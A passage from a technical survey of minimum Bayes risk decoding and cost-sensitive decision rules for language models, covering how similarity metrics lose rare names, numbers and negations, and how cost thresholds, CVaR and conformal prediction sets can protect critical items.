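Chen and colleagues tested QUIT with three language models on 19 language pairs. QUIT made translation 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast, with almost no change in automatic quality scores. Two older methods that reduce only the number of comparisons cut the total time by 1% to 5%.

Early stopping can miss a rare item. A name with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in the first 64 samples and a 99% chance in 512. In practice this matters little, because MBR decoding would almost never choose an output for a name that so few other samples contain.

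### Comparing in both directions

Many utilities depend on which text is the candidate and which is the supposed correct one. BLEU mainly measures what share of the candidate's words and phrases occur in the other text, so swapping the two can change the score. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use comparisons in both directions. They turn the utilities into numbers that behave like probabilities and score each candidate by

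sum over y of √( P(y|h)^α × P(h)^β × P(h|y)^γ × P(y)^δ )

P(h|y) is the utility of h against y divided by the total utility of all candidates against y, and P(y|h) is the same for the reverse comparison. P(h) and P(y) are overall weights for the candidate and the sample. The exponents set how much each part counts. Sakai and colleagues treat α = β = 0 and γ = δ = 1 as ordinary MBR decoding, although a square root inside a sum can change the ranking.

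They tried nine values for each exponent, with 256 candidates per sentence in the translation tests. The best settings depended mainly on the utility and hardly on whether the task was translation, summarisation or image captioning. The benefit was small. With settings chosen on an English–German test set from 2022, the score on the 2023 set rose from 50.05 to 50.18 out of 100 on chrF, which measures shared character sequences.

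### Building an answer instead of choosing one

Ordinary MBR decoding can only return one of its candidates. If one sample has the right drug but the wrong dose, and another has the wrong drug but the right dose, it can't combine the correct parts. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) remove this restriction for answers with a simple structure, such as a list. They convert each sample into a set of items and compute the set with the lowest expected number of errors.

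If an item belongs in the answer with probability p, including it causes 1 − p errors on average, and leaving it out causes p. The answer with the fewest errors on average therefore contains exactly the items with a probability of at least one half. Suppose that, of 20 sampled summaries of a consultation, all 20 mention metformin, 15 mention atorvastatin and nine mention a penicillin allergy. If these frequencies are used as the probabilities, the chosen summary includes both drugs and omits the allergy.

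| Item | Share of samples | Expected errors if included | Expected errors if left out | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Atorvastatin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Penicillin allergy | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |

The rule drops the allergy because it counts a missing item and a false one as equally bad. It can even return nothing. Tomov and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and three samples answer "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". No ocean has a majority, so the rule returns the empty set. They regard this as a useful way for a model to abstain. That may be true for a trivia question, but an empty list of allergies could be dangerous.

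This method also needs less computation, because counting items takes time proportional to the number of samples, not its square. With 20 samples per question, it reduced the average number of wrong or missing answers on questions with several correct answers.

| Model | Beam search | MBR, best sample | MBR, constructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
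| Qwen3 4B | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

Most of the improvement came from questions on which the samples disagreed. For trivia questions with a single answer, the method amounts to a majority vote and did about as well as beam search.

For news summaries, Tomov and colleagues represented each text as a set of facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". With all four models, the constructed summaries had fewer wrong or missing facts in total than those from any other method. But with each model, either greedy decoding or another search method had a higher F-score, which balances precision and recall. Part of the reduction in errors may have come from leaving out facts that only a minority of samples contained.

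The same calculation gives a measure of uncertainty, the expected number of errors in the chosen answer. In the consultation example it is 0 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, and almost two thirds of that comes from the missing allergy. In four of the five types of task, this measure predicted answer quality better than the other uncertainty measures tested. A system could use it to show a doctor the allergy as a possible omission.

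### Why MBR decoding drops what few samples contain

MBR decoding recovers the warfarin warning because most samples contain one, though the wording varies. It does not help with the two similar-sounding drugs, where the common name has a probability of 0.7 and the rare one 0.3. If the utility is 1 for the right name and s for the wrong one, the common name scores 0.7 + 0.3s and the rare one 0.3 + 0.7s, so the common name scores higher whenever s is below 1. With only two possible outputs, MBR decoding is equivalent to a majority vote over the samples.

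A more general result appears in Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney's *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors in ASR* (2010). If the mode has a probability P of at least one half, and the loss is the number of word changes between two transcripts, then MBR decoding returns the mode. To see why, let d be the number of word changes between the mode and some rival transcript. Choosing the rival costs d extra errors if the mode is correct. If some third transcript is correct, the rival can save at most d errors, because one can always reach it by way of the mode. The expected number of errors therefore rises by at least

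P × d − (1 − P) × d = (2P − 1) × d

which is never negative when P is at least one half.

The mode of a long transcript rarely has that much probability, but the same thing happens to individual words. If the samples line up word by word, a candidate's expected number of errors is the sum, over positions, of the share of samples with a different word there, so the best candidate has the most common word in each position. A rare drug name in 30% of samples loses to a common one in 70%, however much the rest of the sentence varies.

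Müller and Sennrich observed this effect in translation. MBR decoding used rare words more often than beam search did, but still less often than human translators, even though the samples contained them at about the right rate. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate containing it matches few of the others.

To keep an item that only a minority of samples contain, a system needs a utility that heavily penalizes losing it, or a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Even an item that most samples share can be lost if changing a name or number barely affects the utility. If a model error keeps the item out of every sample, no utility can recover it.

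Schlüter and colleagues also measured how often the choice of rule matters. They rescored lists of up to 10,000 transcripts from older recognisers, using the number of word changes as the loss.

| Test set | Segments where every rule gave the same transcript | WER, MAP | WER, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper text | 95.8% | 3.95% | 3.78% |
| European Parliament, Spanish | 79.4% | 9.63% | 9.49% |
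| European Parliament, English | 73.5% | 9.77% | 9.67% |

The gains were much smaller than Jinnai's, and they came entirely from the minority of segments where the rules disagreed. Those segments were also the least reliable. For the newspaper text, MAP decoding had a WER of 16.6% where the rules disagreed and 3.3% where they agreed. A system that runs both rules could therefore ask someone to check the transcript when they disagree.

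## Why the similarity measure decides whether names and numbers survive

MBR decoding can lose even an item that most samples share if the utility, its measure of similarity, gives that item too little weight. Many newer utilities are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Their scores match human ratings of overall translation quality more closely than BLEU scores do, but some give almost the same score when a number or name is wrong.

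### Numbers and names in MBR translations

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) found this problem with COMET, a neural network that rates a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and a human translation. The researchers trained models to translate between German and English on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. They drew 100 ancestral samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction for MBR decoding. They tried BLEU, chrF++ (which counts shared character sequences and words) and two versions of COMET as utilities. The 2020 version of COMET was trained on overall quality scores, and the 2021 version was trained on errors marked by annotators.

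One German source sentence gave 1970 as the year Green left the band. MBR decoding kept the year with chrF++ as the utility, but with COMET it returned "Green left the band in 1980". In cases like this, most of the samples had the correct number, so a vote on the year would have chosen it.

Amrhein and Sennrich measured how common such errors were by comparing the numbers in each output with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human translation. The table shows F-scores out of 100.

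| | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR, chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR, BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR, COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR, COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

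Beam search did better than MBR decoding in every column, whichever utility MBR used. It matched or slightly beat the human translator on numbers, probably because the automatic check rewards literal copying. The check counts "fifteen" for "15", or "15:00" for "3 pm", as an error.

Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers in the MBR outputs by hand. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, with little difference between utilities. The rate of genuine errors was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with COMET 2020 and 16.6% with COMET 2021. They didn't check the beam search outputs by hand, so some of its lead over MBR with BLEU and chrF++ may come from more literal translation.

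The samples also cause some of the errors. In another test, an oracle picked the sample closest to the human translations instead of the one closest to the other samples. With COMET 2021, this raised the F-score for numbers from 82.4 to 91.4 into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 into German, so comparing candidates with flawed samples caused many of that version's errors. The oracle still scored below beam search in all four columns with every utility. Random samples probably contain more wrong numbers and names than beam search output does, so taking the candidates from beam search might avoid some of these errors.

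### What a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich then directly measured how small changes to a translation affect its COMET score. They took a human translation, scored it against the 100 samples, changed one number, and scored it again. They either added, deleted or replaced a digit, or substituted a different number. They did the same with the letters of names and ordinary nouns. The table shows the average drop in score. The measures use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

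| Utility | Number changed | Name changed | Noun changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET 2020 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| BLEU | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.05 |
| chrF++ | 1.32 | 2.31 | 1.41 |

Damaging a noun lowered the COMET score six times as much as damaging a number. Replacing one digit lowered it by only 0.011 in German and 0.024 in English. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a slightly better choice of words can easily outweigh a wrong year. The pattern was the same with human translations instead of samples as the comparison, where the average drop was 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns.

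BLEU is more sensitive to errors in numbers than in nouns because nearly every correct translation writes a number like 1970 the same way, while a noun often has several good translations. Many samples will use a different translation of the noun, so an error in it doesn't lower the score against them.

COMET had looked safer in a 2021 competition, where it mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. But candidates in MBR decoding rarely differ in only one place. *ACES* (2022), a collection of test sentences for translation metrics, therefore has three levels of difficulty for numbers and names. At the easiest level, the two candidates are identical except for the error. At the hardest, the correct candidate is a loose paraphrase such as "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though", while the wrong one copies the human translation and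 changes only "Madonna" to "Garza". To rank them correctly, a metric must penalize one wrong name more than a whole sentence of different wording. When developers entered their metrics again a year later, *ACES* (2023) found mixed results, with no general improvement across its 68 types of error.

Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair COMET by retraining it. They added 61,000 translations with a deliberately damaged number or name to about 640,000 rated translations, and lowered the human rating of each damaged one by a fixed amount. With the largest reduction, the average drop in score for a changed number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than for a noun. Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun.

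With the retrained COMET as the utility, the F-score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. For names, it rose from 65.3 to 66.5 into English and from 54.2 to 60.5 into German. In each case, either BLEU or chrF++ still gave a higher F-score. Adding more damaged examples made COMET less sensitive again. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, so similarly that later training can't fully separate them.

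The study covers one family of neural metrics, one language pair and a translation model that was small even in 2022, so its error rates of 4.4% to 16.6% are weak evidence about current products. But any utility that gives too little weight to an item can cause the item to be lost.

### A warning label and a measure that ignores "not"

The similarity measure can also decide whether a negation survives. In the warfarin example, the instruction has a probability of 0.16 and each of the six warnings has a probability of 0.14. MBR decoding chose a warning because the similarity measure gave higher scores to outputs that agreed on whether to take the medicine.

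Now suppose the utility depends mostly on shared wording. "Take this with warfarin" shares four words with "Do not take this with warfarin", while "Warfarin and this medicine do not mix" shares few words with the other warnings. Let the utility be 1 for identical outputs, 0.8 between the instruction and any warning, and 0.7 between two different warnings.

| Candidate | Identical output | Other outputs with the same polarity | Outputs with the opposite polarity | Average utility |
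|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take this with warfarin | 0.16 × 1 | none | 0.84 × 0.8 | 0.832 |
| Any one of the six warnings | 0.14 × 1 | 0.70 × 0.7 | 0.16 × 0.8 | 0.758 |

Polarity here means whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The dangerous instruction is selected, although 84% of the probability is on warnings, because it is the closest overall match to texts that say the opposite.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the utility when two outputs differ in polarity. With a penalty of 0.4, the utility between the instruction and a warning falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The instruction then averages 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.496 and a warning averages 0.14 + 0.70 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.694, so a warning scores higher. Any penalty above about 0.11 would give the same ranking.

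More generally, suppose that a share q of the samples has one version of an item and the rest have another. A penalty of d costs candidates with the first version (1 − q)d on average and candidates with the second version qd. The first version therefore gains

qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

If 80% of the samples contain 1970 and the others contain 1980, a penalty of 0.2 for a mismatched year gives 1970 an advantage of 0.12. That is slightly more than the typical difference of 0.111 between two correct translations under COMET.

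Such a penalty can't protect a critical item when q is below one half, because the advantage is then negative. For the rare drug name with a probability of 0.3, the advantage is −0.4d, so a larger penalty makes the name even less likely to survive.

### Recognising that an item has changed

To apply a penalty, a program must detect that two texts disagree about an item. Simple pattern matching works for many numbers, but it penalises "fifteen" for "15" and fails when a translator converts units. In an example from *ACES*, a German source mentions a stretch 100 feet long. "30.5 metres" is correct and "100 metres" is wrong, but only the wrong version has the same number as the source.

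Errors in names are harder to detect automatically. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tried to identify which of the errors that annotators had marked in human translations involved names, using rules such as looking for a capitalised source word that was missing from the translation. The best rule was right in 64% of the cases it flagged overall, 65% for Hebrew–English and 0% for English–Spanish. When they used the other two language pairs to estimate the number of name errors in Hebrew–English, they got zero, but the true number was 55.

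A list of negation words easily detects "not" but misses "unclear" or "dissatisfied", as in the translations from Chinese described earlier. A penalty based on such a list would treat "not clear" and "unclear" as opposites.

Specialist terms need their own list. *TermJudge* (2026) uses a glossary to find a subject's terms in a document, locates their translations, and asks a language model whether each translation is correct. This is more flexible than exact matching, which would reject a valid variant of a term. But the method can check only terms that the glossary and the search for variants cover, and a mistake in locating a translation can lead to a wrong verdict. The judge was also much better at detecting that a term was wrong than at classifying the error, but a penalty requires only detection.

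Comparing samples with each other also leaves out the source. If the source has 1970 and most samples have 1980, a number penalty makes the error harder to remove. A check against the source could catch it. Kim and colleagues suggest training metrics to check that names in the translation are consistent with those in the source.

### Overfitting to one measure

A utility chosen to protect certain items also affects the rest of the output. Müller and Sennrich showed this for the length of German-to-French translations. Human translations averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR decoding averaged 18.0 with a version of chrF that emphasises precision, and so penalises extra material, and 20.9 with a version that emphasises recall, and so penalises missing material. Too much emphasis on precision is risky for critical items, because the easiest way to avoid a wrong detail is to leave it out.

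*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) compares five utilities on English–German translation, with 256 candidates per sentence. BLEURT, like COMET, is a network trained on human ratings. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words. The table shows the change in four scores relative to a baseline without MBR decoding.

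| Utility | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

Whenever the utility was one of the four scores, it rose the most. The same happened with two other versions of MBR decoding.

Soetedjo and colleagues regard part of the problem as noise in the table of utilities M, which has a row for each candidate and a column for each sample. They use singular value decomposition to write M as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, then keep only the k strongest and average what remains. This raised scores on a range of other measures when the utility was a neural metric, but worked less well with measures of surface overlap. The method could remove erratic scores, but it can't restore a distinction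 that the utility never made, such as the difference between 1970 and 1980 when a metric gives them nearly the same score in every comparison.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked such gains with human raters. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and had raters mark errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. MBR decoding with a single neural metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and sometimes significantly worse. Other neural metrics often rated the same outputs as improvements, so evaluating with a different metric doesn't reliably show whether the translations improved.

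The raters found that fluency often improved but accuracy usually got worse. In Chinese product reviews translated into English, for example, using the neural metric MetricX as the utility reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

In one Chinese sentence, the seller had "not yet" sent something and could ship it in the afternoon. With MetricX or xCOMET, a version of COMET, as the utility, MBR decoding returned a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". Both metrics gave the translation with this invented detail a better score than the plainer, correct one from greedy decoding.

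Earlier studies had found that raters did prefer MBR outputs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, and that recent language models are already so fluent that MBR can add little. Their study had only one rater per translation and didn't count errors on names, numbers or negations separately.

### Combining several measures

Different metrics have different weaknesses, so combining them may avoid errors that one metric alone would miss. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination included both neural metrics and overlap measures such as BLEU and chrF. Human raters found it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best method for five of the six language pairs. It also avoided the "in stock" error.

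In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) built combinations of measures specifically to catch wrong names and numbers. They tested them on machine translations, each paired with a copy that contained one added error. The table shows how often each measure scored the original higher than the copy when the error was critical.

| Measure | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 79.3% |
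| chrF | 90.8% |
| COMET | 95.8% |
| COMET trained with damaged numbers and names | 95.5% |
| Weighted average of COMET, BLEU and chrF | 96.9% |
| COMET with BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs | 97.0% |
| COMET with a label for each word that differs from the human translation | 96.5% |

The best combination removed over a quarter of COMET's errors, while training on damaged examples didn't help. BLEU's poor result doesn't necessarily contradict Amrhein and Sennrich, because its score often stays the same when the error is in a word that the human translation doesn't contain. Comparing candidates that differ in one place is the easiest kind of test, so 97% is probably too high an estimate for MBR decoding.

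Averaging several metrics can still select a translation with a wrong number, even if one metric penalizes the error. If nine metrics rank a fluent translation first of 128 candidates and a number check ranks it last, its average rank is 1 × 0.9 + 128 × 0.1 = 13.7, which may still be the best. A separate penalty for wrong numbers would be more reliable than giving the number check a tenth of the weight.

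### Newer metrics and model judges

Tests from the second half of 2026 show that newer metrics still have some of these weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tested five of these metrics on translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They kept each machine translation fixed and damaged the human translation used to score it. This resembles MBR decoding, where the comparison texts are samples that may contain errors.

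Changing a single letter can reverse the polarity of the human translation. In one German example, "eine Laufzeit" (a running time) became "keine Laufzeit" (no running time). Scores usually fell after the reversal, and rose in only 7% of cases with xCOMET and 4% with MetricX. But the drop was only about a third as large with xCOMET, and a fifth with MetricX, as the drop from garbling 30% of the words in a way that left the meaning intact. This matters in MBR decoding because differences in wording can outweigh a small drop for the wrong polarity.

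The results for names are harder to interpret. When the human translation contained a wrong name, the score rose in 27% of cases with xCOMET, 23% with MetricX and 98% with chrF, where the average rise was 43 points out of 100. A wrong name alone should hardly ever increase the number of shared characters, especially by that much. In the published German example, most of the rest of the sentence had also changed, so the figures probably reflect those other changes too.

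Measures of overlap are not a safe alternative, because they also average over the whole text. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted half the characters in news articles in three different ways and had a language model reconstruct the text.

| How the deletions were chosen | BERTScore | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Names preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By word length | 0.948 | 0.714 | 76.0% |
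| By word frequency | 0.931 | 0.664 | 72.2% |
| By estimated effect on BERTScore | 0.948 | 0.748 | 65.3% |

The last method scored highest on both measures, by a very small margin on BERTScore, but lost the most names. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in translation, where a text can be fluent and close to the human version but have a different date, unit or name. For translations from Classical Chinese, *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that neural metrics were much better than overlap measures, but that no single metric was reliable for every type of error.

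A language model can instead answer a specific question about the item. In their negation study, Nguyen and colleagues used COMET only for overall quality, because such metrics often misjudge polarity. To check the negation, they asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether the main clause of each translation was affirmative or negated. They counted unclear or missing clauses as failures. Such a judge can recognise "unclear" as a negation without a word list, but its answers may depend on the model and the instructions. *TermJudge* didn't measure how much its verdicts would change with a different judge or a reworded prompt.

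A judge could also supply the polarity penalty in MBR decoding without comparing every pair of outputs. It could label each sample once as affirmative or negated, and ordinary code could subtract the penalty wherever two labels differ.

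## Giving costly errors more weight

To keep an item that appears in only a minority of samples, a decoding rule has to penalize omitting it more than adding it by mistake.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the correct text contains some item. If the system leaves the item out, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of losing an item that belongs there. If the system writes it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of adding one that doesn't. Writing the item is cheaper when

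p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

When both errors carry the same penalty, the threshold is 0.5 and the system writes whichever version is more probable. Suppose the two drug names have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the penalty is 10 for missing the rare drug and 1 for wrongly writing it. The threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, so the system should write the rare name every time. Suppose also that the system could interrupt the doctor to ask, with a penalty of 0.5.

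| In 1,000 recordings, the system | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the common name | 300 | 3,000 |
| Writes the rare name | 700 | 700 |
| Asks the doctor | 0 | 500 |

Writing the rare name cuts the total weight of the errors by more than three quarters but more than doubles their number. This is an improvement only if the weights are right. That is doubtful when the choice is between two drugs, because a patient who wrongly gets the rare drug also goes without the common one. Unequal weights make more sense for warnings and allergies, where an unnecessary entry is often just a nuisance.

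Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any choice between two options. In one of his examples, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and then applying the costs to its probabilities. Changing the share of rare examples in the training data, a common alternative, had little effect on the learning methods he examined.

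With the same threshold, the summary would include the penicillin allergy, which nine of the 20 sampled summaries mentioned but Tomov and colleagues' rule left out. With weights of 10 and 1, it would include any item that appeared in at least two of the 20 samples.

### When to ask

Asking the doctor has a lower expected loss than writing the common name when 10p is more than 0.5, and a lower expected loss than writing the rare name when 1 − p is more than 0.5. So the system should write the common name if p is below 0.05, ask if p is between 0.05 and 0.5, and write the rare name if p is above 0.5. If the loss from asking were more than about 0.91, asking would never be worthwhile.

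A chat system can abstain by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model, in its instructions, how confident it must be to answer and what the penalty is for an error. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Most benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it.

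A formula for abstention in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. The paper sets the target error rate among the outputs that a system returns at

cost of abstaining / cost of an error

If abstaining has a penalty of 0.5 and a wrong output has a penalty of 10, the target error rate is 5%. That is the right limit on the probability that any one output is wrong, but it is too loose as a limit on the average error rate. If 5% of the returned outputs are wrong, their average penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, the same as for abstaining, so the system does no better than one that always abstains.

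### When the probabilities are wrong

A cost threshold works only if the model is calibrated. Suppose a model gives a drug name a probability of 0.04 in each of 1,000 recordings, but the doctor says that name in 200 of them. The rule writes the other name every time, at a total cost of 2,000, when asking would have cost 500. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds give no guarantee when the probabilities are overconfident. MBR decoding has the same weakness, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that few studies have examined whether the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one.

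Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would also push a name below the threshold of 0.09 if the name has a true probability of 0.15 and only one alternative.

Even good probabilities can be wrong in a new setting. In the earlier example of a muffled recording, the sound favoured the rare name by a factor of 5, but doctors dictated the common one 50 times as often, so the rare name had a probability of 9%. In a transplant clinic that uses both drugs equally often, the same sound should give it 5/(5 + 1) = 83%. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, which in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), is

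new odds = old odds × (odds of the item in the new setting / odds in the old setting)

It assumes that only the frequencies have changed and that each name sounds the same in both places.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. A model that gives the rare name a probability of 0.3 in each of 1,000 recordings can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the 300 that contain it from the rest. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports this problem in software that sends support requests to the right team. Cost-based thresholds chosen on separate data lowered the estimated cost for all four classifiers trained for the task. But in seven tests with prompted language models, a fixed threshold sent every ticket to a person, because the models' confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were right.

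Telling a language model the costs and letting it decide is riskier still. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small Gemma and Qwen models short case descriptions, such as one of a student who had failed every course. The models first estimated the probability of an event, in this case that the student would drop out. Then, in a fresh conversation, they received the same facts and the costs, and had to choose whether to act. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold for acting is again 0.09.

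When the models answered without reasoning step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also changed the stated probabilities by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would explain. When the researchers replaced some of the costs with irrelevant text, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, and training on worked examples helped further. A simpler precaution is to ask the model for the probability without mentioning costs, then compare it with the threshold in ordinary code.

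Larger models can also apply a threshold imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the instructions specified a threshold, it gave its own confidence only about two thirds as much weight as the threshold.

### Worst-case choice and conditional value at risk

Another way to protect a critical item is to give less weight to average results and more to bad ones. The most extreme version is the worst-case or minmax rule, which picks the output whose lowest possible utility is highest.

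Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme because it averages over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed a way to minimise it for financial portfolios, where the outcomes are losses. In decoding, one can estimate a candidate's CVaR by comparing the candidate with many samples and averaging only the lowest utilities.

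Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a leaflet needs a warning. Omitting a needed warning scores 0, including an unneeded one scores 0.8, and making the correct choice scores 1.

| Output | Average utility | CVaR, worst tenth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| With the warning | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Average utility drops the warning, while CVaR and the worst-case rule keep it. The fraction chosen for CVaR determines how improbable a warning can be before CVaR drops it.

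| Rule | Keeps the warning if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.167 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.10 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.02 |
| Worst case | 0 |

For a simple choice like this, CVaR has the same effect as changing the costs. An average-utility rule would also have a threshold of 0.02 if omitting the warning were 9.8 times as costly. CVaR is more useful when there are many possible errors and nobody has set a cost for each. Like MBR decoding, it can't keep an item that none of the samples contain.

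A different weakness of the worst-case rule is that it favours vague answers. For the label that has a 0.84 probability of being a warning about warfarin, suppose a clear warning scores 1 if right and 0.5 if wrong, while "Ask a pharmacist about warfarin" scores 0.6 either way. The clear warning averages 0.92, but the worst-case rule picks the vague sentence because its lowest score is 0.6 rather than 0.5.

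### Conformal prediction sets

A language model gives every text some probability, so a worst case over all possible texts would be absurd. The rule needs a shorter list of possibilities, and conformal prediction is one way to make it. The method requires examples with known answers that the model didn't see in training. The software scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the list for a new input contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.07. For the two drugs, it would contain both names.

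The list is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the examples. But the 90% is an average over all inputs. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a method can reach its target overall and still miss it for a particular category of question. For example, if 5% of recordings mention a rare drug, a system could miss every one of them, cover 95% of the rest, and still reach 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.

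For free text, software usually has to build the list from sampled answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that such a list can't cover a correct answer that was never sampled. If the samples include the correct answer for only 80% of inputs, no way of choosing among them can reach 90% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee only when the permitted error rate is above the lowest rate achievable with the samples.

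A list also doesn't show how probable its entries are. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that a list suits a worst-case choice because it gives the user no numerical estimate of the risk. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that combining a list with a worst-case choice is the best policy for someone who wants to maximise value at risk, the utility that an action achieves with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For someone who wants the highest average utility, calibrated probabilities are the right tool.

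Unlike CVaR, value at risk ignores how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are. If the leaflet needs the warning with probability 0.08, leaving it out scores 1 in 92% of cases, so its value at risk is 1 and choosing by value at risk drops the warning. CVaR over the worst tenth is only 0.2 without the warning and 0.8 with it, so choosing by CVaR keeps it. A 90% prediction set can have the same problem as value at risk, since it may leave out the possibility that would do the most harm.

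Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays, using an image classifier and four possible actions. Choosing the action with the highest average utility meant taking no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse method reduced that share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%.

However, the average-utility rule did so badly partly because of the utilities, which the researchers drew up with the help of AI. In their table, extra tests for a healthy person score 6 points lower than doing nothing, and doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient scores 8 points lower than extra tests. If every patient either was healthy or had COVID-19, the rule would favor extra tests over doing nothing once the probability of COVID-19 exceeded 6/(6 + 8) = 0.43. A doctor who thought a missed infection was far worse than an unnecessary test could have lowered that threshold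 by changing the utilities and keeping the same rule.

### A test on tutoring and peer review

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of these rules for language models. It covers two tasks on which experts often disagree: replying to a student who has made a mistake in maths and reviewing a scientific paper. In each task, a hidden choice affects what a good text looks like. For tutoring, it is the teaching strategy, which can be to focus the student on part of the problem, probe their understanding, say something generic or tell them the answer. For reviewing, it is the score the paper deserves.

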